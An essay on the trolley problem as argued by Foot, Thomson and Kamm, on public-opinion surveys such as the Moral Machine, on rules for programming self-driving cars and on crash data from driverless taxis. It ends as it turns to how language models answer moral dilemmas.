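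Other critics object to the inference from behaviour. Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, repeats Block's point about the lookup table, but his better argument is a comparison with fruit. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people were working hard to make convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine that learned from human writing than from a person. This is a reason to test machines harder, though, and a machine could answer the objection by passing enough hard tests.

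Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, sets a standard that may be impossible to meet. He argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent to explain what they do. In his view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But any machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism, whether or not it is intelligent, so a thinking machine would no longer meet this standard once its builders fully understood it. Knowing that a model was trained to predict text also tells us little about how it solves a particular problem.

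Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. They also say that current systems fall short of the original standard because they handle novelty badly, struggle with long chains of reasoning and rely on people to set up their tasks. They dismiss reports that models had solved open problems in mathematics, arguing in part that some of those problems were merely obscure.

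These claims are testable, and some already look dated. Astra earned its ARC-AGI-3 score on unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known and long-standing problem in mathematics. Neither result shows that these systems are reliable in ordinary work, but much of the economic evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite against them comes from studies of earlier models.

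Their most useful evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the material included warnings about uncertainty. A test that compared only the verdicts would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal to anyone acting on the answers.

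## What is the trolley problem a problem about?

Comparing verdicts also misses the point of the trolley problem. The problem is to explain why you may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, or cut up a healthy patient to give his organs to five others.

The cases are contrived so that two principles imply different answers, and your judgement of what seems right then counts against one of them. Kamm (2013) points out in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that giving people a realistic way out would not help. If the driver had a spare brake, for example, both principles would imply the same answer.

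### Foot and the doctrine of double effect

Foot was interested in the doctrine of double effect because Catholics relied on it in arguments about abortion. They held that a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but may not crush a child's skull during labour to save the mother, because the surgeon would then intend the death. Many non-Catholics called this sophistry, but Foot saw that they still had to explain why the tram driver may kill one man to save five when the judge may not frame an innocent man to save five hostages.

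In the doctrine's sense, you intend a harm if you aim at it for its own sake or as a means to something else. The doctrine does not excuse every harm that you merely foresee. Foot mentions merchants who knowingly sold poisonous oil for cooking. They wanted money and did not want anyone to die, but we would still call them murderers.

A person's aim is not always clear. In a story Foot retells, some cave explorers let a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the exit while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they want only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot expected supporters of the doctrine to reject this excuse, but she thought they would find it hard to say how close a result must be to an aim to count as part of it. In one version, the man's head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others if they do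 nothing. A strict rule against intending an innocent person's death forbids using the dynamite even then.

Foot's hospital case is more damaging. Five patients will live if the hospital makes a certain gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death is of no use to anyone, so it is a side effect, like the death of the man on the tram track. Yet it would be wrong for the hospital to make the gas. A supporter of the doctrine can reply that it allows only some harmful side effects, but then something else must explain why it allows the death the tram driver causes and not the one the hospital would cause.

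Kamm adds a case in which the driver turns the trolley only to kill an enemy who is on the other track. This driver intends the death and is plainly a bad man, but the five need saving just as much, and Kamm thinks it is still permissible for him to turn the trolley.

### Injuring and helping

Foot proposed that the important distinction is between negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, and positive duties to help people. Negative duties are generally stricter. For example, you may not murder someone to get food for your starving children, even though your duty to feed them is as strict as any duty to help.

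Whichever way the tram driver steers, he will injure somebody. He has a negative duty not to injure the five men and the same duty to the one, and since he can't fulfil both, he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, can avoid injuring anyone. He has a negative duty not to kill the innocent man and only a positive duty to rescue the hostages, so he may not do what the driver does. The hospital is in the same position as the judge, so Foot's account gives the right answer about the gas.

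In another of Foot's cases, all the duties are positive. One patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug, and five others need a fifth of it each. Foot thought we should save the five. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a short reply printed straight after Foot's essay. She argued that a doctor who gives the whole supply to the one patient wrongs none of the five, because none of them can say that the drug was owed to him in particular, and it did not go to waste. She agreed that there being more of them is a good reason to help the five, but denied that a doctor who ignores it necessarily acts badly.

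### From driver to bystander

Foot's account depends on the fact that the driver will kill the five if he does nothing. Thomson's 1976 article "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem" removed this feature. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) quotes her case of Frank, a passenger on a trolley whose driver has announced that the brakes have failed and then died of shock. If Frank doesn't turn the trolley, he kills nobody and only lets five people die. By Foot's principles he must therefore leave it alone, but Thomson thought that anyone who would permit the driver to turn the trolley would permit Frank to turn it too.

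The footbridge case is also in the 1976 article. In 1985, Thomson took the agent off the trolley, creating the switch case, and contrasted it with a case she called Transplant. A surgeon has five dying patients who need organs. A young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs and he says no. In Foot's terms, the surgeon and the bystander face the same choice, since both can either kill one person or let five die. If the bystander may act and the surgeon may not, the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain why.

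Thomson used a variant of the surgeon case to argue that Foot's account can't be saved by counting the people an agent will end up having killed. In this variant, the surgeon poisoned his five patients to inherit their money, and now repents. If they die, he will have murdered five people, but if he operates, he will have killed only one. He still may not kill the young man, because his choice *now* is between killing one person and failing to save five, and he may not kill somebody to improve his own moral record.

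The switch case suggests that Foot's account forbids too much, and Kamm argues that it also allows too much. Suppose the driver himself can save the five only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. He will kill five people if he does nothing, so on Foot's account he should do the lesser injury and press the button, but Kamm thinks that pressing it is impermissible.

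### The loop

A more promising idea is that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not. Thomson tested for this by asking whether you could still save the five if the one person had vanished, but she gave up the test because of the loop case.

In this case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main one, so a trolley sent down it would reach the five from the other side. The one man on the side track is so large that his body will stop the trolley before it gets that far. You now need his body to save the five, just as the surgeon needs the young man's. Thomson thought you may still turn the trolley, because a bit of extra track cannot make a major moral difference. If she is right, needing somebody's body to save the five is not what makes it wrong to push the man off the bridge. Her verdict also counts against the doctrine of double effect, since hitting the man is now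 your means of saving the five.

The verdict on this case is less secure than those on the others. Thomson noticed that some people were more uncomfortable about turning the trolley here than in the switch case. A supporter of the doctrine can say that their discomfort is justified, because with the extra track, saving the five depends on the trolley hitting the man.

Thomson's own explanation was that you may kill the one to save the five if two conditions hold. You save the five by making what already threatens them threaten him instead, and your means of doing so don't themselves infringe an important right of his. The surgeon fails the first condition, because organ failure threatens his patients and he does not redirect it to the young man. The person who shoves the man off the footbridge fails the second, because the shove infringes the man's rights even if he lands unhurt. By contrast,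 if you turned the trolley and it miraculously missed the workman, you would have done him no wrong.

Thomson argued that even if you only wobble the handrail the man is leaning on, instead of shoving him, your means include toppling him, because they include everything you have to bring about for the trolley to threaten him. The table compares the explanations.

| Case | If you do nothing | Do you need the one person? | Are Thomson's two conditions met? | Usual verdict |
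|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | You kill five | No | Yes | You may act |
| Switch | You let five die | No | Yes | You may act |
| Loop | You let five die | Yes | Yes | You may act (disputed) |
| Hospital gas | You let five die | No | No | You may not |
| Footbridge | You let five die | Yes | No | You may not |
| Transplant | You let five die | Yes | No | You may not |

Thomson's conditions fit every verdict, but they don't really explain them. She called her principle a "distributive exemption", which allows you to redistribute a harm that will fall on somebody anyway, and she admitted that it wasn't clear to her why this alone should be exempt. She also thought that the bystander wrongs the workman by killing him, even though killing him is permissible. This would account for the unease some people feel even about the switch.

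### Thomson changes her mind

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. As Kamm sets out the argument, Thomson gives the bystander a third option. He can turn the trolley to the right and kill one workman, turn it to the left and kill himself, or do nothing. Thomson held that if you want to do a good deed and could make the necessary sacrifice yourself, you may not impose it on somebody else, other things being equal. The bystander therefore may not turn the trolley to the right. He also doesn't have to turn it to the left, because giving up your life for strangers is admirable but not required. So he may let the five die.

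Without the track on the left, this is the ordinary switch case, and Thomson argued that the bystander still may not kill the workman. If he would have refused to die for the five, he can hardly consider himself entitled to make another man do it, and even if he would have been willing, that doesn't mean the workman is. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) agrees that your willingness to die to save five people would not permit you to kill someone else to save them.

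On this view, Foot was right. The driver may turn the trolley because he would otherwise kill five people, but a bystander may neither turn it nor push anyone, so there is no difference between the switch and footbridge cases to explain.

Thomson's argument is weakest in the step from three options back to two. Suppose you could get a badly injured stranger to hospital either in your own car or by taking your neighbour's without asking. You should take your own. But if you don't own a car, it doesn't follow that you must leave the stranger where he is. Taking the neighbour's car was wrong only because you could have used your own. Killing a man is far worse than taking a car, and it may be wrong in both of Thomson's cases, but she needs another reason to show that it is.

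Even if Thomson's new verdict is correct, part of the puzzle remains in Kamm's case of a driver who may turn the trolley onto one man but may not topple another in front of it, even though in both cases he would otherwise kill five people. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that Thomson was wrong to change her mind, but grants that every solution is controversial.

### What most people think

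Thomson relied on her own judgement and that of the people she asked. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected some 70,000 responses in ten languages to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. They found the same pattern everywhere, though its strength varied considerably between countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, reports that usually about four-fifths of people favour pulling the lever and about half favour pushing the man. Support in the loop case falls between the two.

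Thomson reported that everybody she asked said no to pushing, far more than the half who said no here. If the same people answered both questions, between 30% and 50% of them would pull the lever but not push the man, and at least another 30% would do both. This last group doesn't see the difference that a solution to the trolley problem is supposed to explain.

The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the pattern to two kinds of thinking. The thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a quick emotional response, which many people follow. The thought of pulling a lever triggers a weaker response, so people rely on slower reasoning, compare five deaths with one and favour pulling the lever. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains and found more activity in regions associated with emotion when the participants considered "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge than "impersonal"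 ones like the switch. Later experiments found that people were more willing to drop the man through a trapdoor by remote control than to push him by hand.

Kamm rejects the idea that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong, so she gives her driver a button. Her view about what people may do is compatible with Greene's account of what moves most of them. But Greene also draws the moral conclusion that we should trust the alarm less and give more weight to the number of lives. His premises are that the alarm responds to physical contact and that physical contact is morally irrelevant. The experiments support the first premise, but the second is a moral claim, which no brain scan could establish. Thomson would say that the shove matters because the man has a right not to be pushed off a bridge.

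A survey can't settle what is permissible either. Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with low relational mobility, where it is harder to replace friends and partners, tended to reject sacrificing one person for several. Perhaps they answered this way because they have more to lose by seeming ready to sacrifice others, but the difficulty of finding new friends is not what would make killing a man wrong. Answers about the switch also depend on which other case people have just read. Such findings matter to philosophers who treat their intuitions as evidence, since they may have mistaken a local or unstable reaction for a fact about morality.

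### Looking for a rule

These cases show which simple rules for action to avoid. "Always save the greater number" would require the surgeon to kill one person to save several, and "never do what will kill anyone" forbids everything the tram driver can do. Choosing a moral theory first doesn't necessarily help. The philosopher Paul Guyer argued that Kant's ethics requires you to throw the switch, because respecting humanity means preserving as many people as you can, while Mahon argues that it forbids throwing the switch.

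Foot and Thomson also disagreed about whether the driver *should* steer towards the one man, as Foot thought, or only *may*, as Thomson thought. An instruction for a car or a language model would have to specify which option to take, so a principle that covers only what is permissible would not be enough.

Thomson didn't expect her principle to give precise answers. She imagined a disused side track where a mayor has set out picnic tables for hospital patients, with a guarantee that no trolley will ever come that way. One patient is having lunch there when a trolley heads for five workmen, and the mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thought it plain that he may not break his promise by turning the trolley, and was greatly surprised that some people thought he may. She concluded that they took the patient's right less seriously than she did, but she had no way of measuring how serious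 a right is. Similarly, Foot did not claim that you may never kill one person to help others, however many would be helped, but she didn't say how many would be enough.

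## Should trolley cases decide how self-driving cars are programmed?

Foot could leave open how many lives would justify killing one person, but engineers who program a self-driving car may need a number. If the car can't stop in time, its software will do something, even if nobody thought about the situation beforehand. In 2015 a group of psychologists and computer scientists began asking the public what the car should do. People can learn a good deal about public opinion from the answers, but they are a poor basis for programming cars, partly because of how the questions were asked and partly because most moral choices in driving are nothing like trolley cases.

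### Cars for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of 182 to 451 Americans each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also placed the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved.

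In the third survey, some participants imagined a relative in the car with them. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but they did not want to buy a car that would make it. On a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer is tempted by a car that protects her first. Governments often solve such problems by making everybody follow the same rule, but participants did not want a law requiring cars to minimise casualties. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

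Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties in dilemmas could lead to more deaths if it put people off a safer kind of car. In an invented example, replacing human drivers would prevent 20,000 deaths a year, and the law would prevent another 20 a year. If the law delayed the replacement by one year, it would take a thousand years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused.

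The surveys are weak evidence of what people would buy. In 2015 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and the participants had just imagined their own deaths in one. Driverless cars have since arrived mainly as taxis, whose passengers don't choose the software. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed the crash reports that American operators of automated vehicles must file, and found that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved an empty car. A maker can program an empty car to hit a wall to spare a pedestrian without putting off buyers.

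### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers helped create the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing somebody, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one scene, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

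In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made by website visitors from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors. The characters could be humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally, and the car either had to swerve to spare them or did not. The website generated 12 of the 13 dilemmas in each session from about 26 million possibilities, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

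People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people were weaker but clear. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally, and weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

The age effect was 0.49, meaning that the probability of sparing characters was 0.49 higher if they were young than if they were old, averaged over everything else in the scene. Since one group always dies, people choosing between a younger and an older group must have spared the younger about 75% of the time and the older about 25%. The figure doesn't show how much more they valued the young, because somebody who would spare a child over one pensioner counts the same as somebody who would spare a child over ten pensioners.

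Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they fell into three groups. The Western group contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern group. The Southern group also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Some of these differences were correlated with social conditions. For example, people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare characters of high status.

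With so many answers, chance hardly affects the global results. The standard error of the age effect, which measures the likely error from chance, was only 0.0008. But a large sample does not correct for who chose to visit the website. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected and may not represent any country's population, so they warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. They argue that the sample is probably close to the internet-connected people most likely to use driverless cars first. However, these cars will also affect pedestrians who have never heard of the Moral Machine, and the sample may not reflect their views.

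### From votes to a rule

Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Some of the same researchers had already built a system that came close to giving them that role. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes how to turn the votes of 1.3 million Moral Machine users into a rule that a car could apply to a new dilemma. The system learns from each user's choices how much weight that person gives to features such as age and number. It then averages the weights across all users, uses the averages to score each possible outcome of the new dilemma, and picks the outcome with the best score.

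Putting these choices to a vote has some merit. The people who will share the road with self-driving cars have a claim to influence what the cars do, and voting is a familiar way to decide when experts disagree. It also produces a rule that others can inspect and criticise, unlike a human driver's reflexes.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how the averaging affects a minority. For a population of two groups with different weights, it finds that the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and that this gap grows as the groups disagree more.

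You can see why with only two features, because each group's weights can then be drawn as an arrow, with both arrows the same length. If the arrow for 30% of voters is at right angles to the arrow for the other 70%, the averaged arrow points only 23° away from the majority's. If all kinds of dispute are equally common, the minority then wins 23/90 of them, or about 26%. With the arrows 150° apart, the minority would win about 13%. People could also exaggerate their answers to pull the average towards their own view.

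This minority would do worse under a separate majority vote on each dilemma, because it would lose every time. So the mathematics alone is not enough to reject averaging. A more basic objection is that some preferences should not count at all, however many people share them. Moral Machine users were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog. A rule learned from their choices would also favour executives over the homeless, and would do so more strongly where people had grown used to inequality. Most of us think a homeless man has the same right to protection as anybody else, and that right would do little to protect him if it depended on winning a vote.

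The website also gave visitors no way to say that a difference between people should be ignored. Visitors who thought sex was irrelevant still had to spare either the men or the women. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when people could also choose to treat both sides equally, most did so for features such as sex and social status. If that is right, some of the 40 million decisions show which group people favor when forced to choose, but are weak evidence of whether they want a car to favor either group.

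### What the German commission ruled out

The German transport minister's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in June 2017. The seventh puts human life above animal life when the two conflict, as nearly everyone on the Moral Machine did. Under the ninth, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features, which iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Germany passed a similar ban into law in 2021.

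The commission's position clashes with the public's strong preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child in a dilemma, though they don't claim that the commission was wrong. A philosopher could defend the public's preference by arguing that a child who dies loses more years of life than a pensioner does. But a rule based on years of life would also favour the healthy over the disabled and the sick, and many people who would spare the child would reject that.

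The ban applies only to unavoidable accidents. A car may still use age to predict what somebody will do, for example by slowing down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult, since children are more likely to run into the road. The ban is relatively easy to obey, because a car that never estimates the ages of possible victims in a crash can't choose between them by age.

The commission was less definite about whether a car may be programmed to sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues read its ninth rule as leaving that question open. The rule also forbids those involved in creating the risk from sacrificing people who are not involved. This seems to prohibit a car from swerving onto the pavement and killing a bystander to save its passengers.

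The commission used trolley cases much as Foot and Thomson did, to find out which principles to accept, and did not try to settle every case. Its eighth rule is that choices between one human life and another depend too much on the situation to be standardised. This is sensible, but engineers must still decide what the car will do, and they are setting a rule for dilemmas even if they program it always to brake hard and stay in its lane.

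### Who decides, and what do they know?

Some philosophers think the comparison with trolleys is a mistake. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out that Thomson's bystander is alone and has seconds to act, while companies, regulators and the public can spend years deciding how a car should behave. Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility, such as whose fault the brake failure was and who must compensate the victims. The bystander also knows exactly what each option will do, whereas a car can only estimate how likely each outcome is.

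Who decides matters less than it first seems. More people with more time should make a better decision, but they still have to make one, and they could include trolley cases in their discussion.

Trolley cases can also include responsibility. Thomson asked about a surgeon who had poisoned his own patients and a mayor who had promised that no trolley would come. The Moral Machine varied whether pedestrians were breaking the law. So the objection applies to the simplest cases, and to anyone who relies only on verdicts about them.

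The objection about risk is more serious, because probabilities can reverse a verdict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car that brakes in its lane has a 10% chance of killing each of five pedestrians, and a car that swerves has a 60% chance of killing one other pedestrian. Braking then leads to 0.5 deaths on average and swerving to 0.6. If the aim is to minimise deaths, the car should brake, but someone who had learned from the switch case to turn away from the five would make it swerve.

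Geoff Keeling replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that a trolley case can be useful without resembling a real crash. It can isolate a moral principle, which we then apply to messier situations together with other considerations. The braking example supports him to some extent. Its arithmetic helps only if you already think that deaths should be added up and compared, and the trolley problem is partly about whether they should be. But Keeling does not explain how engineers should apply principles from cases with known outcomes to cases involving risk. It isn't obvious, for instance, that exposing 100 people to a 1% chance of death is as bad as killing one person for certain.

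The reply also assumes that trolley cases yield a principle, which Peter Königs doubts. In *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he distinguishes an optimistic solution to the trolley problem, on which our differing verdicts respond to a morally important difference between the cases, from a pessimistic one, on which they do not. An optimistic solution would help with cars, because the same difference could matter in crashes, but he thinks one is hard to find. He finds the pessimistic solution more plausible and concludes that people who work on the ethics of cars should rely less on intuitions about particular cases and more on general moral judgements.

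If Königs is right, trolley cases are relevant to cars mainly as a warning against relying on reactions to particular cases, and the Moral Machine consists entirely of such reactions. But his advice to rely on general judgements instead works only if those judgements are sound. Most people reject the reasonable-sounding principle "minimise the number of deaths" in the case of Thomson's surgeon, because of their intuition about that case. It seems better to use each kind of judgement to correct the other, while being wary of verdicts that vary with irrelevant details.

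### The choices in ordinary driving

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the important ethical questions about self-driving cars arise in mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, turning across oncoming traffic or entering a busy junction. The car does not have to hit anybody in these situations, but its designers still have to decide how much risk to impose on whom, and how much delay to accept to reduce that risk.

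A real trolley case would be unusual, because the car must detect the people in time to choose between them but too late to stop, and must still be able to steer accurately. Heather Roff, in *The Folly of Trolleys* (2018), adds that the trolley problem misdescribes how such a car works. The car's information about its surroundings is always uncertain, so it uses its sensors to estimate how likely various possibilities are and selects the action with the best expected score. The moral decisions are in how actions are scored, for example in how much weight a possible collision gets relative to a late arrival.

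Small changes to the scoring can matter a great deal, because cars repeat ordinary manoeuvres so often. Take the gap a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wider gap cuts the risk of killing the cyclist by 1 in 100 million per pass. No passenger or cyclist would ever notice such a change. But if cars pass cyclists 10 billion times a year, the wider gap saves

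10,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 100 lives a year.

Now suppose that unavoidable dilemmas occur 20 times a year, and that the best rule for them saves one more life each time than the worst. Choosing the best rule over the worst would then save 20 lives a year, a fifth as many as leaving a wider gap. The true numbers could be quite different, but anyone who wants engineers to concentrate on dilemmas should have some estimate of them.

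Awad and colleagues reply to this objection in their 2018 article. They say the frequency of dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, since drivers who die can't report one and survivors may not realise they were in one. They also argue that we must agree on the answers beforehand, however rare the cases are. A rare case does need a rule, but its rarity affects how much harm a bad rule can do, and so how much effort the rule deserves.

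A better reply is that ordinary driving contains the same conflict in a less visible form. A car that leaves cyclists a wider gap has to move closer to oncoming traffic. If this raises the risk of a death in a head-on collision by 1 in 500 million per pass, the wider gap still saves 100 cyclists a year but also kills 20 people in cars. Whoever sets the gap is choosing between the two groups, even though nobody ever has to choose between a particular cyclist and a particular passenger. Bonnefon and his colleagues made this point themselves in a later article on trolleys and bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some cars that protect the car at the expense of pedestrians.

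So Himmelreich and Roff are right about where engineers should look, but a trolley case can still help engineers see what they are deciding. Most people would presumably accept the wider gap, but most would not if it saved 20 cyclists and killed 100 people in cars, rather than the reverse. The hard cases lie in between, and they involve considerations that Thomson's cases leave out, such as the fact that the people in the car chose to bring a heavy vehicle onto the road and the cyclist did not.

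Two accidents that closed driverless programmes also support Himmelreich and Roff. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) recounts that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a car run by the company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Investigators of the Uber crash asked why the car had not recognised the woman and braked. In the Cruise case, the question was why the car kept moving after the collision. Working out whether to spare the young or the many would not have prevented the injuries in either case.

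### A choice or a policy?

Abby Everett Jaques raises another objection to the Moral Machine in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019). She argues that it has people judge what one car should do on one occasion, whereas programmers set a policy for all the cars they program. An act that seems harmless or even kind when one driver does it may be unjust when thousands of cars are programmed to do it.

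The best choice in a single crash may be a bad policy for all cars, as an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin shows. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. If this happened once, it would seem best to hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. But if every car did so, wearing a helmet would make riders more likely to be hit, and some might stop wearing one. The policy could then cause more deaths than it prevented. It would be unfair to careful riders even if nobody changed their habits.

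Participants in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to spare athletes over overweight people. One driver's split-second choice is a misfortune for the person who dies, but programming all cars to hit the heavier person would be a decision to put overweight people at higher risk every time they cross a road.

A defender of trolley cases can answer that we can imagine policies as well as acts. Lin's motorcyclist case is also imagined, with stipulated outcomes, and we learn from it by asking what would happen if the choice were repeated. Jaques's objection therefore counts more against the Moral Machine's framing than against thought experiments about crashes.

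Thinking about policies can also make it easier to justify saving the greater number. Suppose six people know that a runaway vehicle will threaten five of them, that the sixth will be on the side track, and that each is equally likely to be the sixth. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the vehicle goes straight on and a 1 in 6 chance if it turns, so all six have good reason to agree beforehand that it should turn. Even someone who accepts Thomson's later view, that a bystander may not kill the one workman, could accept this policy because everyone affected had reason to want it.

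The argument fails when people know which position they are likely to be in. Someone who cycles everywhere and never uses a car gains nothing from a policy that protects passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk. To use the argument, a car's designers would have to show that their policy lowers the risk for each group of road users, or give those it makes worse off another reason to accept it.

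### A survey is not an answer key

Travis LaCroix, in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), accepts that trolley cases have a use in philosophy, but he objects to researchers using dilemmas to validate a machine, as if a high score showed that it made moral decisions well. A validation test needs correct answers, and trolley cases don't provide any. The Moral Machine uses what most of its visitors preferred instead, so a car that always matched those preferences would show that it could predict survey answers, without showing that its decisions were morally right.

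This is a strong objection to using the Moral Machine as a test, and it matters more now that researchers put the same questions to language models and compare their answers with the visitors'. The objection applies less to dilemmas whose answer hardly anyone disputes. If a car's software would run over a person to avoid a cat, its engineers should find out before the car is on the road, and an imagined case is an easy way to do so. Failing such a check is good evidence of a fault, but passing it shows very little because almost any sensible program would pass.

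Königs's pessimism strengthens LaCroix's case. If our reactions to dilemmas are unreliable even as evidence about morality, they are worse as a standard for scoring a car's decisions. A company still has to check that its car divides risk acceptably, but it can do this by counting who gets hurt.

### Where driverless taxis reduce risk

The most recent peer-reviewed figures come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), one of Waymo's own safety publications. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The study covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, and compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same cities.

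The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where those with a reported injury were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and single vehicles also fell significantly. None of the 11 crash types became significantly more common.

Waymo has since published figures, not yet peer reviewed, for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes with a reported injury that Waymo had with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance.

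| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected across all crash types, and intersections account for 389 of them. Most of this improvement comes from crashes that did not happen. A rule for choosing victims could not have achieved it, because such a rule applies only once a crash is unavoidable and affects who gets hurt.

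Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provide an outside check, though their paper is also still a preprint. They read the reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often.

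IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction in crashes of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figures to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and included crashes without injuries. These choices may explain part of the gap in San Francisco. Waymo's cars do seem to crash less often than people, but how much less depends on how you make the comparison.

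Jang's analysis compares the types of crash rather than their frequency, so it doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in Himmelreich's example, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. Driverless cars were also often stationary when they were hit, so their software was not choosing between victims. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles in the same position.

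None of this shows how a driverless car would behave in a real dilemma, and it isn't yet much evidence about deaths either. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even human drivers might have had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied.

However, the breakdown by type of crash helps show how the cars divide risk. A company could protect its passengers at the expense of people outside, as a bull bar does, and a single overall crash rate might hide this. Waymo's figures show large reductions in crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well. Nobody can check the other American companies the same way, because they don't publish the miles they drive and no federal rule requires them to.

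## What do trolley dilemmas show about language models?

Researchers have put the Moral Machine's questions to dozens of language models. The larger models usually choose to save a person over a dog and more lives over fewer, as most people do. On other questions, such as whether to spare the young or the old, their answers often depend on wording that doesn't affect who dies.

### How a dilemma becomes a test item

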